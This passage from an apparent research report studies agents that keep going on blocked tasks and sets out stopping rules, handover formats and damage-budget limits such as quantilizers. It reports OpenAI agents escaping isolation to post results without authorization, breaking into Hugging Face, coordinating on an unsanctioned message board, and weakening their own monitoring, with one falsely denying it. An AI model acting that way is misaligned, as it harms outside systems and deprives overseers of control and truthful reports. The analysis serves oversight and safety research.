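In ten further settings, the violation rate under these conditions was 62%. When the rules were restored, there were no violations in 250 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. The researchers also tested summaries, which agent software uses to shorten a long history. Agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them.

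An agent can't recognize a conflict with a rule it no longer sees, so every summary also has to include the stopping rule. Keeping the rules visible isn't always enough, though. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, agents had access to the documented rules but still often broke them when there was no permitted way to finish. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. A direct test would vary only whether the task can be finished within the rules.

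### Stuck agents at OpenAI

One run of an OpenAI model shows both the benefit and the risk of persistence. OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the challenge's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. Earlier models had given up at this stage, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted the result.

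The discovery was real progress, since later record-setting entries built on it. The model had already made the discovery when its environment blocked the post, so stopping there would have lost none of the research. By persisting, the model achieved only the publication, which OpenAI had not authorized.

A much more serious incident followed in July 2026, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Agents left their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had also set up an unsanctioned message board, where they shared information and coordinated their work.

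In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI connects this behavior with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

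An unsolved task may still be solvable, and agents may have spent longer on the hard ones. Participation in the message board also varied with reasoning effort, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to work were more likely to probe their environment and eventually join. Since OpenAI didn't vary difficulty, persistence and access to the board separately, these figures can't show how much each contributed.

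Training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. One agent had to set a particular time for a post on a test website, but its interface had no way to do this. It found a way outside the intended tools and was rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that such out-of-bounds probing increased during part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

Impossible tasks are especially harmful in training if the grader rewards an attempt at one, because GRPO strongly reinforces the only rewarded attempt in a group. An agent that correctly reports that the task is impossible would get no reward unless the developer had designed the grader to accept that answer.

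During the incident, OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and messages between agents drew more agents in. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's usual coding software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its level under the simpler research setup. So the same model can behave very differently depending on its instructions and the software around it.

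In about 1,300 records of agents' runs, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to report. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used other AI agents to search the records, so it may have missed cases. Still, many agents recognized that their actions were outside the task, and this rarely led them to hand over.

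ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, though the company had no satisfying explanation.

The experiments are stronger evidence about causes than the incidents are, because the researchers changed one condition and measured the result. They show that pressure to continue can increase violations, and that a handover option with instructions to use it can reduce them. The incidents suggest that stuck agents can cause serious harm outside experiments, but they don't show how often this happens or whether persistence is the cause.

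### How persistence differs from an exploration bonus

An entropy bonus changes which actions a policy tries, while persistence changes how long it keeps trying. A persistent agent may vary its actions very little, for instance by repeating the same denied edit for dozens of steps. The doubling of violations that Lee and colleagues found is therefore not an estimate of an entropy bonus's effect.

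An entropy bonus can make a rare action more likely in each attempt, and persistence adds attempts, so either can make rare behavior more likely to appear. In the repair example, 1,000 independent attempts under the reference policy carry a 0.1% chance of damage. If an entropy bonus as strong as the KL penalty flattens that policy, damaging actions rise to 1 in 1,042 attempts, and the chance of damage over 1,000 attempts rises to 62%.

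The formula for the honest share of passing attempts, p/(p + f), also applies here. On an impossible task p is zero, so every passing attempt is an exploit, whether it came from a bonus or from persistence alone.

Attempts within one long run are not independent. An agent remembers what has failed, and once it has tried the permitted remedies, a larger share of its remaining ideas may be forbidden. The order of events in ImpasseBench fits this explanation. If it is right, the risk per step rises during a blocked run, so the last 40 steps are riskier than the first 40.

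### A stopping rule based on evidence

An agent should hand over once it has identified a specific obstacle, the permitted remedies have failed, and it has no other permitted way to remove the obstacle. Breaking a rule never counts as an option, however valuable the task is. Before handing over, the agent should finish and save any useful work that the obstacle doesn't affect.

A count of steps or failures is a poor substitute because different observations carry very different amounts of information. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of error come from a persistent barrier. The rest are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a temporary error. After k failed retries, the probability of a persistent barrier is

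0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k).

| Failed retries | Probability of a persistent barrier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 7 | 97% |

Now suppose the agent checks the folder's permissions instead. If this check reports a barrier in 99% of cases where one exists and in 1% of cases where none does, a single positive result raises the probability from 20% to 96%. One good check is then worth more than six retries. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

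The remaining uncertainty has to be weighed against the cost of interrupting someone. Let b be the probability that the task is blocked, s the chance that another permitted attempt succeeds if it isn't, and T the cost of a handover, including the delay. If L is the expected cost of the attempt, including possible damage, it is worth making only if

(1 − b) × s × T > L.

If a handover takes 20 minutes of work and s is 50%, another attempt saves five minutes on average when b is 50%, but only 24 seconds when b is 96%. If the attempt has an expected downside equivalent to one minute of work, the agent should try again in the first case and hand over in the second. Under the same formula, a quick and safe retry is worth making while a temporary fault is still likely, so the agent is less likely to hand over too early.

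A plateau with no identified obstacle can have any of the causes described earlier, and more varied attempts help with some of them. Passing the task to a stronger agent may also help. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker agent can pass its work to a stronger one. In one example, the weaker agent got stuck repeating menu actions while standardizing fonts. The stronger agent took over at step 11, wrote a script and finished the job. But if the obstacle is a missing permission, the stronger agent will lack it too, and may be better at getting around the restriction.

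Agents often fail to act on the evidence they have, so someone or something else should also apply the rule. A count of failures can help decide when to ask for a review, but it shouldn't decide the outcome. *LEASH* has a suitable prompt, which asks the agent what its recent actions have achieved and whether its current approach can finish the task or has stalled. The prompt explicitly allows the agent to continue, so it doesn't push an agent that is making progress to give up. However, a review prompt should supplement a monitor rather than replace it, because self-criticism did little for GPT-4o.

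The people supervising an agent also need a rule for when to stop it. About two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security alert led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity in the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that stopping it wasn't required. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is stricter than the agent's own rule, which lets it keep working until it has evidence of an obstacle. The stricter standard makes sense after a severe alert because pausing for a false alarm wastes some computing time, while missing a real problem may harm outsiders.

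### What to put in a handover

A good handover lets someone else act without reading the whole record of the run. Chen and colleagues ask for it to include the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help the agent needs and a sign that work can resume. A useful report for the read-only folder might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Obstacle | I can't save changes to the source folder. It belongs to the administrator, and the system refused my request for write access |
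| Progress | I found the cause of the bug and saved a proposed fix in a separate file. I have not tested it |
| Request | Please give this account write access to the source folder only |
| Resume when | The account can save a file in that folder |

In ImpasseBench, a language model judged 74.1% of the handovers at persistent barriers to be sufficient and the rest to need clarification. Agents almost always described the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of reports gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. Kimi K2.5 handed over in 82.0% of runs, but only 52.7% of its reports were sufficient. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest share of sufficient reports, at 92.1%, but it was also the judge. The judging was blind to which model wrote each report, though GPT-5.6 Terra may still have preferred its own style.

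*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that a handover needs a specific recipient, an acknowledgment from that person, and a clear statement of what the agent must still do. Otherwise the agent can hand off responsibility that no one has accepted. For example, an agent that stops partway through moving a database may need to keep the old copy running until someone replies.

The recipient then has to check what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, covers the related case in which a monitor stops a run. It advises developers to keep the records, have the responsible person compare the agent's actions with the intended work, and not retry the blocked task automatically. Stopping a run doesn't undo its earlier actions, and some actions may finish before the monitor reacts.

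The advice against automatic retries should also apply when an agent stops on its own. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the software sent an agent back to work when it tried to stop, even though stopping was correct. Software that restarts unfinished tasks should therefore treat a handover as a valid ending and wait to restart them until a person has changed the permissions, the rule or the task.

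## Setting the limits before the run

When an agent hands a task back, someone has to decide whether to end the search or loosen its limits. That decision is easier to get right if people set the limits before the run, when they have no half-finished result to tempt them. They also need to choose the kind of limit carefully, because limits that look equally strict can allow very different amounts of damage.

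### The average log-ratio and the largest ratio

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. In the repair example, this limits the probability of the one-in-a-million damaging action to 0.01%. It also limits the quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Now suppose a policy has a KL cap of 4.6 nats and no other limit. To find the worst case, treat everything except the damaging action as a single outcome. If the policy takes the damaging action 38% of the time, its divergence is

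0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × ln(0.62/0.999999) = 4.882 − 0.296 = 4.586 nats,

which is within the cap. The action has become 380,000 times as likely, but the logarithm shrinks that ratio to 12.8, and KL divergence then averages it with the slightly negative value for everything else. A KL cap limits the average log-ratio, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio.

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places the two measures in one family, in which the logarithm of the largest ratio is never smaller than the KL divergence. Capping the largest ratio therefore also caps the KL divergence, but the largest ratio can still far exceed 100 when only the KL divergence is capped.

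The table also lists two other limits. The χ² limit of 99 is the highest χ² divergence that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reach. The last row limits KL divergence in the reverse direction, averaging over the old policy's choices instead of the new one's.

| Limit | Highest chance of the damaging action | Highest chance of an honest fix on the stuck task |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
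| χ² divergence of 99 | 1% | 10% |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 57% |
| Reversed KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 99% | 99% |

The reversed version matters because the training algorithm TRPO uses it, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains. This version penalizes a policy for dropping old actions but hardly at all for taking up rare ones. TRPO applies the limit to each update and normally sets it far below 4.6 nats, but even 0.01 nats would let one update raise the damaging action to 1%. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that actions the old policy never took don't count toward this limit. Ordinary KL divergence at least rules those out, which is why Cohen and colleagues prefer it to total variation distance. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability, so it lets a policy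 start doing things the reference never does.

The strictest limit also restricts legitimate fixes the most. But an engineer who has decided what chance of damage is tolerable can calculate the largest allowed ratio by dividing that chance by the reference policy's damage rate. There is no such simple calculation for a KL cap.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, criticize the usual practice of tuning a divergence budget by trial and error. Their method takes a level of risk the user will tolerate and uses data from a safe policy to set a maximum for the ratio. It then filters the optimized policy's actions to stay within that limit, so the same trained policy can serve users with different tolerances. In experiments on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit improved the results because the search wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.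 However, the method needs data that are informative about the harm, and a few thousand safe attempts provide little information about a one-in-a-million event.

### A schedule for repeated stalls

Suppose an engineer uses a quantilizer, starting with q = 1/16 and halving q each time the search stalls. Each round executes one action outside the isolated environment. Before the run, the owner of the affected systems limits the whole run to 0.001 expected damaging actions, or at most one per 1,000 such runs on average. The last column assumes that only honest fixes pass the tests.

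| Round | q | Limit on expected damage | Total so far | Chance of a fix on the stuck task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.000016 | 0.000016 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 1/32 | 0.000032 | 0.000048 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 0.000064 | 0.000112 | 0.64% |
| 4 | 1/128 | 0.000128 | 0.000240 | 1.28% |
| 5 | 1/256 | 0.000256 | 0.000496 | 2.56% |
| 6 | 1/512 | 0.000512 | 0.001008 | Exceeds the allowance |

Five rounds fit. The remaining 0.000504 would pay for another round at q = 1/256, but not for one at 1/512.

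Halving q is reasonable when nobody knows how rare solutions are. On the ordinary task, the first round finds a fix and uses less than 2% of the allowance. If solutions are rarer than 1 in 16, someone who knew their frequency could set q to that value immediately and be sure of picking one. With halving, q ends up too low by less than a factor of two, and all the earlier rounds together use less of the allowance than the last one. The total is therefore less than four times what the informed person would use, provided the allowance doesn't run out first.

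On the stuck task, a guaranteed fix needs q = 1/10,000, which would use up ten times the allowance, and the five rounds have only about a 5% chance of finding a fix. Reducing the damage rate helps much more than adjusting the schedule. If removing unneeded permissions made damage ten times rarer without affecting fixes, nine rounds would fit within the allowance, with a 62% chance of a fix. If the damage rate were actually 1 in 100,000, only two rounds would fit.

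With the example's real tests, the five rounds would produce about 0.55 passes on average, of which 0.5 would be exploits. Most of the allowance would go toward worthless passes, so the engineer should improve the tests first.

Attempts that affect real systems count against the allowance even if the quantilizer doesn't select them. Suppose the engineer draws 160 attempts in the first round and picks one at random from the best ten, which gives q = 1/16. If all 160 run on live systems, the expected damage is 0.00016 instead of 0.000016. The second round needs 320 attempts and the third needs 640, which would bring the total to 0.00112 and exceed the allowance, so only two rounds fit.

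Training on passing attempts can also use up the allowance. Russo proves that perfectly imitating successful attempts can't lower the success rate, and describes the method as conservative. But an attempt counts as successful whenever the grader accepts it. On the stuck task, only 0.11% of attempts pass, so imitating them can make a passing attempt about 909 times as likely. If the damaging actions pass the tests, one action by the new policy could use up 0.00091, nearly the whole allowance.

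Adding up the rounds also assumes that the reference policy's damage rate stays the same. If one action deletes the backups, ordinary behavior becomes more dangerous in every later round. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but it relies on the assumption that costs are independent.

### How clinical trials divide an error allowance

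Medical researchers face a similar problem when they check a trial's results before it ends, because every check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* explains the usual solution, called alpha spending, by comparing a 5% error allowance to $5 in a bank account. A trial with three early checks might spend $1 on each and keep $2 for the final analysis. The article says that allowing a 5% error at each of the four checks would raise the total to about 20%. That is an upper limit, since four independent checks would give 18.5%, and checks of the same growing dataset overlap, which lowers the total further.

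*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares several ways to set the thresholds for five checks. The Pocock method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every check. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts very strict and ends with a threshold of about 0.04. Halving q resembles the O'Brien-Fleming method, because the fifth round accounts for 52% of the spending. Spending functions, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, are more flexible. They fix how much error a trial may have spent by each stage, but not the exact dates of the checks. This also suits a search that may stall, since nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

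Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply the same idea to systems that modify themselves. One of their schedules gives test number k an error allowance of

δ/(k(k + 1)),

where δ is the total. The first test gets half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the sum never exceeds δ however many tests there are.

An engineer can always make a statistical test stricter, but a damage allowance eventually runs out, because even a system that copies the reference policy exactly causes damage once in a million actions. An allowance of 0.001 therefore covers at most 1,000 executed actions, whatever the value of q.

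The same accounting applies to guarantees that hold "with high probability". *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) gives an upper bound on the chance of failure that holds with probability at least 1 − ω during policy updates. If ω, the error allowance, is 1% for each update separately, the allowances for 300 updates could add up to 300%, which guarantees nothing. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, avoid this by requiring the allowances for all steps to add up to no more than the allowance for the whole run.

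### The order of work

The engineer should start with work that uses few resources and can be undone, and use the allowance last. People can agree on the following records and approvals before the run.

| Step | Record to keep | Who may approve a wider limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the reference and the allowance | The saved reference policy, the evidence for its damage rate, the total allowance and the schedule for q | The owner of the systems that could suffer damage |
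| Diagnose the stall | What triggered the diagnosis, and the result of each test | No one. Diagnosis uses the existing limit |
| Audit the grader | Its version, the passes people checked and the exploits they found | The grader's owner, who should not be running the search |
| Widen the search in isolation | The value of q, the number of attempts and every connection to the outside | The engineer, down to the scheduled q. The system owner, for any new connection |
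| Test what the search found | The exact candidate, the fresh test results and all failed tests | A reviewer who did not produce the candidate |
| Spend more or stop | The amount set aside before each action, the balance and the reason | The system owner, by granting a new allowance in writing |

During diagnosis, it is worth checking whether the search is producing good candidates that the tests fail to confirm. Cai and colleagues study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools, and show how extra experiments can help distinguish this problem from a shortage of good candidates. More exploration can help with a shortage, but if good candidates keep failing for lack of evidence, the engineer needs more test data.

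The audit should come before any increase in pressure, and the search should not be able to influence its result. Ai and colleagues found that giving agents control over judging inflated the agents' scores. Their system keeps its evaluator private and records changes to the task list from software events rather than from agents' reports. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) does let a system edit its evaluator, but only when the evaluator's results differ from those of the real-world one. It advises different rules for edits that guide the search and edits that define correctness. Approving a new search prompt should not also mean approving an easier test.

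The search can then explore more widely in isolation, perhaps with a separate explorer model. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify. They include isolated environments, limited network access and a scan of the test runs for reward hacking. Isolated attempts are exempt from the allowance only while the isolation holds, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs. If an attempt reaches a real system, the engineer should stop the run and count against the allowance every attempt that had the same access.

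Candidates need testing on fresh tasks, because the best score among many candidates is usually partly luck. Wu and colleagues simulated a search for better settings for a numerical program, with 40 rounds per run. When the search adopted whatever did better in a quick check of eight tasks, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement, at an error tolerance of 0.001. Stricter tests require more comparisons. Suppose a candidate is five percentage points better, the total error allowance is 5%, and the engineer wants an 80% chance of confirming the gain. According to a formula in the paper, about 8,100 paired comparisons are enough for the first candidate and about 13,100 for the tenth.

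The fresh tasks should include ones the system could already do. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change improves its results on those tasks enough to add three percentage points to its overall success rate. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that implies the overall gain is at least 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 points if results on the other 80% shift by two points on average. If they shift by five points, the change could make the agent worse overall.

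*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a useful check for software repairs. A model writes its own tests from the bug report, and the system accepts a test only if the unrepaired code fails it. This removes tests that any code would pass, though a test can still check for the wrong thing. The system uses the official tests only to measure the final result, not to guide the search.

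Once a candidate has passed, the engineer can execute it and count it against the allowance. Wu and colleagues require a system to set aside each test's share before the result is known, to count failed and interrupted tests, and to keep the count through a restart. A damage allowance needs the same rules, because otherwise a search that crashes and restarts could use the full allowance several times. The system should also be able to record that it gave up. Sengupta's system logs a decision and the error allowance used in every round, and "no solution found" is a valid decision.

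If the allowance runs out, the agent should hand over to the system owner. The owner can grant more, but should first check what has changed since the original decision, such as a better grader, fewer permissions or a promising new idea. The stall alone is no reason to accept more damage, because a long run of failures makes it more likely that the next passing result is an exploit.

### Comparing the methods

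An engineer might combine these methods by training an explorer with a novelty bonus, limiting measured harm with a constraint, and using a quantilizer to choose which attempt to execute. The conservative methods are the hardest to combine with a push for variety. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, lowers the scores of answers that look unusual and whose quality is therefore uncertain. This works against exploits if they look more unusual than good answers, but on a stuck task a legitimate fix is also unusual, and its score may fall as much.

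| Method | What it bounds | What people must know | What happens at a plateau | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-triggered program search | Nothing | How to recognize a stall | It tries new tactics, parents or starting points | It treats an exploit as progress and builds on it |
| Entropy bonus | Nothing | A weight that prevents collapse without causing an explosion | Rare actions become more likely | Output becomes nonsense, or damage rises faster than fixes |
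| Novelty bonus | Nothing | What counts as new | Unfamiliar results earn more | It rewards new exploits and can weaken other abilities |
| KL penalty | No firm limit. It puts a price on the average log-ratio | A good reference and the right price | A high enough reward outweighs the price | Rare, enormous grading errors can raise the score with no real gain |
| KL cap | The average log-ratio | A good reference and a safe budget | The policy can't move further once it has used the budget | One rare action can use the whole budget |
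| Limit on each update | The size of one step | A safe step size | The policy can keep drifting | Many small steps add up |
| χ² cap | The average ratio | A good reference and a safe budget | Rare solutions remain fairly rare | It restrains useful and harmful rare actions alike |
| Quantilizer | The largest ratio, at 1/q | The reference policy's damage rate | It mostly picks failures until q is low enough | Each cut in q raises the risk, and the factors multiply over dependent steps |
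| Constrained reinforcement learning | The average of a measured cost | How to measure the harm | The multiplier can show whether the limit is holding progress back | It misses harm that is unmeasured or too rare to appear in training |
| Conservative reinforcement learning | Losses compared with a known policy, or reliance on poorly known actions | A safe starting point, a default policy or a good record | It may stay stuck | It rejects the unfamiliar action that would solve the task |
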